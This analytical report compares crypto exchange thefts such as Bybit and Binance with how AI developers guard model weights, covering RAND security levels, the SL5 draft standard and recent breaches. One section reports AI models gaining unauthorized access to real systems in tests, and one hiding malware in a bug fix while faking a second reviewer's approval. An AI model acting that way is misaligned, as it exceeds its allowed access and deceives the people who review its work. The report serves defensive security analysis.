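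*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Anthropic 10% for setting measurable containment thresholds. Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" and only vaguely indicated what resources this would take. A measurable threshold might be a chance of less than 1% per year that a team of ten criminals could steal the weights. Nobody could verify such a number exactly, but testers could produce evidence against it.

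Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to secure because the number of data centers is growing and AI capabilities are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. It also thinks thieves will have more reason to steal weights as the company closes off easier ways to get a model's abilities.

One of those easier ways is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and the new model improves on tests of high-risk skills. To defend against this, the company gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning and shortens some of the text the model writes between tool uses. In Anthropic's own tests, these defenses clearly reduced what a copier gained in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. The company calls them "not yet highly robust".

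Stealing weights would also let a thief get around safeguards that distillation can't get around. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited users can access, but Fable 5 runs with extra software that blocks dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run them without this software and would in effect have Mythos 5.

No outsider has reviewed the August report at Anthropic's request. thezvi points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can ask for a review but didn't. Anthropic has little reason to invent weaknesses, so its admissions are more reliable than its description of what works.

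### What other developers disclose

OpenAI published its most detailed description of its security in June 2024. More than one person had to approve access to the storage holding research models' weights, and the research network could connect only to approved internet addresses. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened security by moving some of its technology to offline computers, putting fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and starting to require explicit approval for outside connections.

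Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND security levels for its more dangerous models, but it doesn't show which level the company has reached. Google has the advantage of running much of its AI on its own chips in its own data centers, so it depends less than Anthropic on other companies' security.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promises to give only a few experts access to a model with critical risks, and to protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. That condition gives Meta a lot of discretion. Theft isn't a concern for models whose weights Meta lets anyone download, such as Llama 2.

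xAI, the developer of Grok, made the boldest claim. Its August 2025 framework said that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker from outside government from stealing critical information about its models. This would correspond roughly to SL3, but the company gave far fewer details than Anthropic to support it.

These statements differ too much in date and detail to support a ranking. Anthropic has disclosed the most weaknesses, but it has also disclosed the most overall, and a competitor with worse security could look better by publishing less.

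### Break-ins and stolen access

In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI using Claude, a competitor's model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They needed less than 72 hours (Bradbury, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, 2026). The research was authorized, and Hacktron says it reached OpenAI's internal code repository and then reported the flaws to the company (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026). There is no public sign that the researchers reached model weights.

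A code repository is still valuable to a thief because it can reveal how a company trains its models, which servers load them and what security checks protect them. Programmers also sometimes leave passwords in code by mistake. RAND's experts would count access to a repository as a step toward stealing the weights.

Three people working for three days is close to the effort RAND expects from an OC2 attacker (one capable person with several weeks). It is far below OC3, which includes ten professionals working for months. The intrusion shows that a small team can now get deep into a leading developer's systems, and that RAND's 2024 estimates of what a given number of people can do may be out of date. It doesn't show that OpenAI's weights are below SL2, because companies guard weights more closely than code.

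OpenAI also pays outsiders who find flaws. In March 2025 it raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). This is a cheap way to find weaknesses that are visible from outside. But the maximum is only a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for an OC3 operation, so the program can't replace a well-funded team that spends months trying to reach the weights.

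The contractors who got a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026 could use the models through a vendor's platform, but they did not get access to the weights or customer data.

xAI had a similar problem in 2025, when an employee accidentally published a key to dozens of private models on the code-sharing site GitHub. A security company that searches for such leaks warned the employee in early March, but the key still worked at the end of April.

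| Incident | What outsiders reached | Did they reach weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2023: a hacker gets into an internal forum | Employees' discussions of AI designs | No, according to press reports |
| xAI, March to April 2025: an employee publishes a key | Use of private models | No sign of it |
| OpenAI, March 2026: a malicious update gets into an internal tool | The tool | OpenAI found no evidence of it |
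| Anthropic, April 2026: contractors obtain a key | Use of Mythos Preview for about two weeks | No, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September 2026: Hacktron | Internal code repository | No sign of it |

OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion that April, but the public learned of it only from a New York Times article in July 2024. The company had decided not to announce the intrusion because the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners.

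### When the models do the attacking

AI models carried out several intrusions in 2026. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards and that an error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

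According to thezvi, the models had this unintended access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. An outside company ran the test environment, which was separate from the systems that hold weights. Still, the environment should have been isolated, and the failure went unnoticed across all those runs. A developer that relies on isolation needs to test regularly whether it works.

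In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times. It had removed the models' normal safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets. In the most serious case, the model hid a malicious program in a genuine bug fix for a piece of public software, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

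That is an attack on two-person review, which developers also use to protect their weights. A company can make the attack harder by giving each reviewer a hardware key and not letting AI agents approve code. But agents already work inside these companies with employees' permissions, so a developer has to consider its own models possible insider threats.

### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force released the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to make developers able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from frontier developers helped write it, and the acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security.

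The design has two zones. Most research takes place in the outer one, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet. This network contains Weight Enclaves, which are separate networks for the machines that need the weights, including those that train and run the most dangerous models. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Staff must carry any larger transfer on encrypted physical media. An enclave can run only code that has passed testing and been digitally signed.

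The draft differs from Anthropic's public description in nearly every respect:

| | Anthropic's public description | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Segmented, but connected to customers | No outside connection |
| Location | Data centers of several cloud companies | Facilities built to adapted US intelligence standards |
| Approval | Two people for access to weights | Two people for sensitive operations, at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group |
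| Entry to the rooms | Not among the ten listed controls | Two fully vetted people present at all times |
| Programs near the weights | Approved programs on employee devices | Only tested and signed code; no interactive programming |

The buildings follow rules for rooms where US agencies handle intelligence. They have interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. The racks that hold the weights need shielding that cuts the power of escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, because a nearby spy could otherwise learn secrets from them.

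Current AI chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Each accelerator would have to protect its own memory even if a thief controlled the rest of the machine, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the main processor for this. The accelerator would also have to resist physical tampering and defend against harmful combinations of approved operations. For example, one approved program might copy a block of memory and another might save data to a log. Each is harmless alone, but a thief could run them in sequence to copy the weights to the log. Chipmakers have to plan these features years ahead, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 won't be able to buy them.

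Vetting staff may be the hardest part. The draft sorts employees into five levels and adds interviews with the candidate and references for the top two. A private company can't search government intelligence records, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that its vetting may be inadequate against a state that spends years recruiting or planting an employee. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US security clearances are too slow for the industry and that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens.

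No one knows how to screen training data reliably. A state could publish text or code that makes a model trained on it misbehave. Isolating the developer's network wouldn't prevent this, because staff bring the data in themselves. The draft requires developers to hold outside data in a separate area and check it first, but acknowledges that the best current methods can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

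### The cost in research speed

Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access could slow the development of AI models. The SL5 draft gives no figure for the delay, but its rules suggest which parts of the work would take longer.

A developer could not serve the public from an SL5 Network, because customers are outside it. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose best model mainly does AI research and that earns more from this work than from selling access to the model. Such a company could still sell weaker models on ordinary networks. A company that depends on selling access to its best model would lose that income.

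The cap on outgoing data also limits how much internal work a model can do. Suppose a developer wants a one-terabyte model to take at least a year to leave an enclave. The connection can then carry about 250 kilobits, or roughly 5,000 English words, per second. If each AI agent writes 50 words a second, the connection can serve only 100 agents. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If reasoning makes up nine tenths of the text, the connection could serve 1,000 agents. A developer that wanted to run a million agents would have to put more of the agents' work inside the enclave or accept a weaker cap.

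Training across several sites would become much harder. Accelerators that train one model together normally exchange updates every few seconds. One speculative option in the draft is to carry updates between sites once a day on physical media. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would run 8,640 steps before receiving updates from the others, and their copies of the model could drift apart. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether this can work. A developer might have to fit each training run into one facility.

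For everyday research, the delay depends on how much of the work needs direct access to weights and how much longer that part takes. The table shows how much research a team would complete in a given time, compared with today:

| Share of work that needs direct access | That work takes 1.5 times as long | That work takes 3 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 71% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |

The two zones are meant to keep that share low. Researchers who only need a model's answers can stay in the outer zone and work fairly normally. Those who study the weights would be affected most, because they couldn't try even a few lines of code without first having them tested and signed. Some of these researchers work on safety and look inside models for signs of deception.

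Thiergart also thought that limiting employees to what their task requires them to know, as strictly as US intelligence agencies do, would reduce AI developers' productivity prohibitively, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data center. The draft therefore allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, linked to the data centers through two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker. It leaves open whether even this would keep out the most capable states.

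Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Government help, such as vetting staff or testing hardware, could reduce some of the delay, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for code to pass review. That wait holds up more work as AI takes over research. A person can do something else during a six-hour wait for a signature, but an agent that could run an experiment every ten minutes misses 36 experiments. The draft would let agents run unreviewed experiments on confined machines in the outer zone, which saves the time but depends on the confinement holding.

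## How Bybit and other robbed firms compare with AI developers

Bybit's signers approved a false transaction, but thieves have robbed other exchanges in other ways. Some of those exchanges ran systems much more like an AI developer's than Bybit's were, so they belong in the comparison.

### Thefts from other exchanges

Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025, updated November 2026) ranks thefts from exchanges by the value of the coins when they were stolen. Five of the ten thefts have happened since May 2024, and the company links six of the ten to confirmed or suspected North Korean groups.

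In many of the earlier cases, thieves stole a key. The Tokyo exchange Coincheck lost $534 million in January 2018 from a hot wallet that held almost all of its customers' NEM, a minor cryptocurrency. Phishing emails had put malware on employees' computers, which the thieves used to reach the private key. Coincheck had not moved the NEM offline or required several signatures to spend it, so the thieves needed only that one key.

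The South Korean exchange Upbit kept most of its coins in cold storage. In November 2025, thieves took about $30 million in Solana tokens from one of its hot wallets but nothing from the cold ones. While investigating, Upbit found a flaw that could have let someone calculate a private key from its transactions on the public ledger, without breaking into the exchange. It isn't clear whether the thieves used this flaw.

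The Indian exchange WazirX had more elaborate protection for the multisignature wallet it lost in July 2024, which held about $235 million. According to the exchange, a transfer needed approval from three of its staff, who used hardware wallets, and then from Liminal, its custody software supplier. Transfers could go only to approved addresses. The WazirX signers saw one transaction on their screens and signed another, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. Liminal's approval should have been an independent check, but it didn't stop the theft, and each company blamed the other's systems.

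Fortune (2025) lists the theft of more than $300 million from Japan's DMM Bitcoin in May 2024 as that year's largest crypto hack. According to the FBI and Japanese police, a thief posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn sent a malicious coding test to an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM's wallet software. The thieves later used the employee's session to enter Ginco's systems, where they probably altered a genuine transfer request from DMM. Japan's limit on hot wallets applied to DMM, but such a limit can't reveal an altered request. DMM never recovered and moved its customers' accounts to another company in 2025.

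Thieves emptied Bitget's hot wallets in September 2026. They used a flaw in another company's security product to obtain internal credentials, then sent false withdrawal commands, according to Crystal Intelligence. Bitget later raised its estimate of the loss from $351.6 million to $387.5 million.

### How thieves used Binance's own signing service

Binance lost about $6.3 billion from its hot wallets in October 2026. Its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. On November 3, the company gave a fuller account, which Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* retells in detail.

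In June, an engineer who worked on the wallets was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the attackers knew his role and who his colleagues were. In September, they used a fake job interview to infect a second engineer's computer. On October 20, working from that computer, they used an internal AI tool to take over the first engineer's machine and a third engineer's. Binance hasn't explained how the tool helped them.

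The first engineer's computer held a token that let him deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On October 29 the thieves used the token to deploy their own container, which sent transfers to Binance's signing service. These transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

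No person had to approve the transactions, because a hot wallet at a large exchange signs too many for people to review each one. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) counts 18.9 million outgoing transactions from the wallet at the center of the theft.

The thieves also exploited an Ethereum feature, introduced in May 2025, that lets a wallet delegate control to a smart contract. They had the signing service sign 50 authorizations for their contract, only one of which was valid. An authorization has to match the wallet's transaction counter, which rises with every payment, so they probably prepared 50 to make sure one would match.

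Threshold signing then hindered Binance's response, because no single key could cancel the delegation and staff had to devise a joint procedure during the theft. The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC, and Binance removed the delegation at 00:10, just over four hours later.

### The record of chartered custodians

There is no well-known case of thieves taking coins from the cold storage of a chartered specialist custodian. Crystal Intelligence's list can't confirm this because it covers only exchanges, but a large theft would be hard to hide because it would show on the public ledger. These custodians are also attractive targets. Coinbase's custody subsidiary, for example, stores the coins of most of the US bitcoin funds that launched in 2024.

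A charter alone does not prevent theft. Fortress Trust, a trust company chartered in Nevada, lost $12 million to $15 million of its customers' cryptocurrency in 2023 after thieves broke into a software supplier. Reports do not describe a theft from cold storage. The payments company Ripple, which was negotiating to buy Fortress, covered most of the loss.

Strict isolation can also lock out the owner. Another Nevada trust company, Prime Trust, lost access to an old offline wallet containing tens of millions of dollars in ether because it could no longer find the devices it needed to open it. According to filings in its bankruptcy, it used customers' money to buy replacement coins.

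In 2016, thieves stole about $72 million in bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Its wallets required signatures from both Bitfinex and BitGo, which is now a chartered custodian but had no charter then. The thieves controlled enough of Bitfinex's systems to send requests that looked genuine, and BitGo's software signed them.

Thieves can also steal offline keys if the device that created them made them too easy to guess. In July 2026, thieves began emptying wallets whose owners kept their keys on Coldcard devices, which never need to connect to the internet. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported the early losses, and Crystal Intelligence estimates that the total could reach $130 million. A 2021 software change had made some devices generate keys with about 40 bits of randomness instead of 128, which leaves about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possibilities. A thief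 who tests a million per second can try them all in 13 days, whereas trying 2¹²⁸ possibilities would take about 10²⁵ years.

The owners were individuals who held their own keys. But a custodian that bought a device with the same flaw could also lose its coins, even if it kept the device in a guarded vault.

### Why the victims are not a random sample

Thieves prefer firms that hold a lot of money, are easy to attack, or both, so the list of victims is weak evidence of how secure the average firm is. If two exchanges have equally good security but one holds a hundred times as much money, thieves will try the larger one more often and may eventually succeed there. The robbed exchange would look less secure than its untouched competitor even though it wasn't.

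Chartered custodians may also have a good record partly because North Korean groups preferred to attack exchanges, whose hot wallets pay out within minutes.

Comparing exchanges with AI developers is harder still. An exchange's coins are worth their full market price to any thief who can launder them, while stolen weights are useful mainly to someone with many AI chips and a use for the model. North Korean hackers may therefore have put far more effort into attacking exchanges. That would explain why many thefts from exchanges have been reported and none from AI developers, regardless of how good their defenses are.

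Robbed firms also get scrutiny that other firms don't. Two security firms examined Bybit's computers, and independent researchers analyzed the altered file and the thieves' smart contracts. If the same people spent a month investigating an AI developer, they might find equally simple mistakes.

The thefts are better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they fail. The WazirX theft shows that four approvals can fail together, however the thieves chose their target. Calculating the failure rate of such wallets would also require a count of the attacks they survived.

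### Eight controls compared

The table compares Bybit, Coinbase's custody subsidiary and Anthropic. Coinbase's subsidiary is a leading chartered custodian, and Anthropic discloses more about its weight security than other leading AI developers. An entry is "documented" if investigators, a regulator, public records or the firm's own admission support it, "claimed" if it rests on the firm's description of its defenses, and "unknown" if there is no adequate public evidence.

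| Control | Bybit before the theft | Coinbase's custody subsidiary | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Documented: keys in separate devices, but signers relied on a live website | Claimed: keys in offline storage | Claimed: segmented networks and egress limits around weights that stay online |
| Hardware | Documented: hardware wallets, with no sign that thieves extracted a key | Claimed: threshold signing | Unknown: no statement that Claude's weights run in confidential computing |
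| Joint approval | Documented: three signatures for each transfer | Claimed: several people approve withdrawals | Claimed: a second employee approves access to weights |
| Checking what is approved | Documented: the last signer did not verify the transaction on his device | Unknown | Unknown |
| Suppliers | Documented: all three signers relied on Safe's website | Unknown: which suppliers could affect a transfer | Documented: cloud companies run many of the servers, and vendors' contractors obtained a key to models |
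| Insiders | Unknown: how it screened signers and other staff | Documented: criminals bribed the parent company's support agents, who could not reach private keys | Documented: its security claim excludes sophisticated insiders |
| Detection | Documented: executives learned of the theft about 30 minutes after signing | Unknown: how soon it would notice an intruder | Claimed: automatic detection of unusual activity |
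| Outside inspection | Documented: monthly solvency audits, which did not cover security | Documented: supervision by New York's financial regulator | Documented: no outside review of its August risk report at its request |

Bybit has the most documented entries because thieves robbed it. A documented control isn't necessarily strong, and an unknown one isn't necessarily weak.

Bybit's check on what people approve failed, and Coinbase and Anthropic have published less about this control than about any other. Coinbase could have excellent software that decodes each withdrawal on a separate machine, and Anthropic could require reviewers to rebuild every program that handles model weights, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

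Bybit's solvency audits show how easily an unrelated check can look like a security review. Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* says that Hacken had audited Bybit's reserves every month since June 2024 but had never assessed its security. A reserves audit compares the coins an exchange holds with what it owes its customers, so Bybit could pass one the day before the theft, when all the coins were still there.

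### The Bybit attack against an AI developer

Suppose that the same thieves wanted a developer's weights and followed the same plan. Each step has a rough equivalent:

| Step at Bybit | Equivalent at an AI developer | Control that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A fake program infects a laptop at Safe | Malware infects an engineer's laptop at the developer or a supplier | A list of permitted programs; security requirements for suppliers |
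| Thieves copy session tokens | Thieves copy an engineer's cloud session | Frequent logins; approved devices and network locations |
| They explore Safe's cloud for nearly two weeks | They look for the servers that load the weights | Temporary access; monitoring |
| They replace a file on Safe's website | They replace a program that handles the weights | Servers that run only reviewed and signed code |
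| Executives approve a transaction they cannot read | Reviewers approve a change they do not understand | A separate rebuild from source code, with a comparison of fingerprints |
| The transaction replaces the wallet's rules | The change raises an egress limit or releases the weights key to a new program | Stricter approval for changes to rules; a limit in hardware |
| Thieves withdraw the coins | Thieves send out the weights | Egress limits; restrictions on storage locations |
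| They put the clean file back | They restore the original program and delete records | Records that an intruder cannot change |

Anthropic says it has several controls against the first two steps. Its list of permitted programs would block an unapproved stock simulator on an employee's laptop, but it doesn't cover the laptops of a supplier like Safe. Hourly logins to privileged accounts would give thieves less time with each token than Safe's 12 hours. But malware that stayed on the engineer's laptop could take a new token after every login, and requests sent from that laptop would come from an approved device.

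Monitoring is more likely to catch a thief who wants model weights than one who wants cryptocurrency, because the weight thief would have to explore more. Safe's smart contracts are public, so Bybit's thieves could practice on an exact copy. Hacken found that they had set up test wallets and rehearsed the same sequence of transactions three days before the theft. An AI developer's internal systems are private, so a thief would have to learn about them from inside, where a mistake can set off an alarm. Stolen source code would let a thief learn some of this beforehand, which makes the September 2026 intrusion into OpenAI's code repository more serious than it might seem.

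Code signing is the most important control against someone replacing a program. At Safe, the thieves apparently wrote the altered file straight to the storage behind the website. If an AI developer's servers check a program's signature before running it, a thief with similar access could replace the file but couldn't make the servers run it. The thief would also need the signing key or have to get the change through review.

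Testing might not expose a malicious program. The malicious code on Safe's website activated only for Bybit's wallet and a test address. A thief could likewise write a program that behaved normally on test machines and copied weights only when it found a particular model. To catch it, a reviewer would have to find the malicious lines in the source code or notice that the program on the servers didn't match the source.

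The last two steps differ most. At Bybit, one approval changed the wallet's rules, and nothing then limited how fast the coins could leave. Someone stealing model weights would still have to send out terabytes of data. Safe's altered file was in place for nearly 47 hours before the theft. Copying a one-terabyte model in that time would require a connection of about 48 megabits per second, which a strict limit on outbound data would not allow.

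An AI developer's situation is more like Binance's than Bybit's. AI developers also run their services in containers, let engineers deploy new ones, and give those engineers AI tools with broad access. A thief with a stolen deployment token could place a program next to the weights without deceiving an approver. The developer can prevent this by requiring a second person to approve each deployment and making tokens expire quickly. Replacing the first engineer's computer in June did not protect Binance for long, because his machine held a token with the same kind of power in October.

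Binance took four hours to shut the thieves out. A similar delay would also do less harm to a developer with strict limits on outbound data, because a thief would have to send 544 megabits per second to copy a terabyte in that time. But these thieves controlled wallet engineers' machines for nine days before taking any coins. A thief with undetected access to a developer's weights for that long could copy a terabyte at about 10 megabits per second.

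### Where the attack belongs on RAND's scale

Bybit's thieves used social engineering, stolen sessions and a compromised supplier, all of which are among the attack vectors RAND lists. Investigators have not reported that they used a zero-day. The thieves took 17 days from infecting the laptop to emptying the wallet, though they must have prepared for longer. Their techniques fit OC3, the RAND class that includes crime syndicates.

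The thieves worked for a government, but that alone doesn't put the operation in OC4. North Korea could pay for more. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and the Bybit theft brought in roughly two to four times that amount. But the thieves apparently didn't need unusual resources.

RAND also warns against judging state operations by the cost of a single attack. A state can reuse tools and trained people, which makes the next operation much cheaper than the first. The attackers deceived Bybit's signers with a method much like the one used against WazirX, so the cost of the Bybit theft alone may understate the capability behind it.

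The Binance theft is harder to classify and could be either a large OC3 operation or a modest OC4 one. It lasted about five months, involved invented companies and at least two fake interviewers, and required detailed knowledge of the wallet system.

Whether an SL3 firm should have stopped the Bybit attack depends partly on which firm it is. A supplier at SL3 very probably should have. The thieves used one programmer's laptop to change a live website that protected billions of dollars, and two independent layers of security should have prevented that.

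There is a good argument that SL3 would have been enough for Bybit. The elite outside testers that RAND requires at that level should have tried a falsified signing screen, because WazirX had lost $235 million that way seven months earlier. Trail of Bits recommends updating a threat model (an analysis of how attackers could get at each part of a system) at least twice a year. On that schedule, Bybit would have reviewed its signing process between the two thefts.

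The opposing argument is that RAND wrote SL3 to keep weights secret, so none of its controls requires a readable display for cryptocurrency transactions. Bybit could have applied every SL3 control to its private keys, kept them secret, and still approved the fraudulent transaction. SL3 also makes it likely but not certain that a defender will stop an OC3 attack, and RAND notes that at least one attack is more likely to succeed when there are many attempts.

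A firm that secured its whole transfer process to the same standard should have stopped the attack, because the technique was known and an independent check was inexpensive. Following only RAND's list might not have been enough.

This gives a developer at or near SL3 some reassurance about an attack like the one on Bybit, but less about the group behind it. Faisal notes that such a developer can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. If an OC3 effort failed, North Korea could return with more people and try for longer, as the Binance campaign showed.

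### Who protected the asset better

Bybit protected its private keys better than AI developers are known to protect their weights. It stored the keys in hardware wallets and used them only for occasional transfers, and there is no sign that the thieves obtained any of them. Anthropic uses its weights continuously and has not described comparable hardware protection for them.

Bybit also required three people to approve each transfer out of its cold wallet, so the thieves had to deceive all three and wait for a transfer that Bybit wanted to make. At an AI developer, a thief who takes over the right program might not need anyone's approval, because the servers load weights automatically.

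This protection was practical because a key is tiny and Bybit rarely needed to use it. On secret protection alone, Bybit has a stronger case than AI developers.

Customers had entrusted Bybit with coins, and the keys mattered only because they controlled those coins. Bybit protected the coins poorly, because one approved transaction could replace every rule, with no delay and no limit on the amount.

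Model weights don't have this weakness, because a thief has to get a complete copy out. An AI developer that limits outgoing data and monitors it well can make several mistakes and still stop the theft, whereas Bybit could not stop its theft once the third executive had signed.

The strength of this argument depends on facts that developers keep secret, such as how low their egress limits are and who can approve a bulk delivery of weights. The argument also doesn't apply to small but valuable discoveries, which a developer could lose as quickly as Bybit lost its coins.

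Developers therefore have the advantage if their limits work as described, largely because the weights are so large. A custodian could gain some of the same advantage by delaying large transfers and changes to a wallet's rules. Bybit had not done so, even though it didn't need to pay customers from its cold wallet within minutes.

### Whose firm was more secure

A firm can protect one asset well and be weak elsewhere, or the reverse. The comparison with Bybit and other robbed firms favors AI developers, but the evidence is thinner.

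Leading developers can afford large security teams and experienced specialists. Anthropic describes several barriers between an employee's laptop and its model weights. Bybit relied on one supplier's website for its largest transfers and had no other way to read them. A team that had planned for each layer to fail would probably have caught this weakness.

Spending and staff don't guarantee security, though. RAND names Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Binance's security team stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026, according to Greig, but Binance then lost more than four times as much as Bybit. The team had left a route from an engineer's computer to the signing service.

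AI developers also have more to defend. Besides the weights, they have to protect research code and customers' conversations, and they have to secure the access given to outside contractors and to AI agents with employees' permissions. Bybit had customers' accounts and a busy trading platform to protect, but only a few people and devices took part in transfers from its cold wallet. This made the transfers easier to secure, but Bybit didn't take full advantage of it.

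The known break-ins don't settle whether Bybit or OpenAI was better defended. Outsiders reached OpenAI's internal code in September 2026, while investigators found no intrusion into Bybit's own network. But the thieves didn't need to enter Bybit's network once they controlled Safe's website, so the investigation can't show how well the network would have resisted them.

Mistakes in everyday work matter as much as break-ins. Hacken attributes 88% of the $764 million lost in crypto incidents in the second quarter of 2026 to operational failures, which stem from how people run a system rather than from flaws in its code. AI developers have had such failures too, such as Anthropic's mistaken belief that a test environment was isolated. As far as anyone knows, these failures did not expose model weights, but they make it hard to assume that a larger company applies its rules more consistently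 than an exchange does.

Bybit's defenses date from February 2025, and the developers' from late 2026. Between those dates, defenders learned from the thefts, and AI models made skilled attacks cheaper. Today's leading developers would probably do better against the thieves of early 2025 than Bybit did, but they now have to stop attackers who have had almost two more years of practice, can use AI to find flaws, and took $6.3 billion from an exchange that was expecting them.
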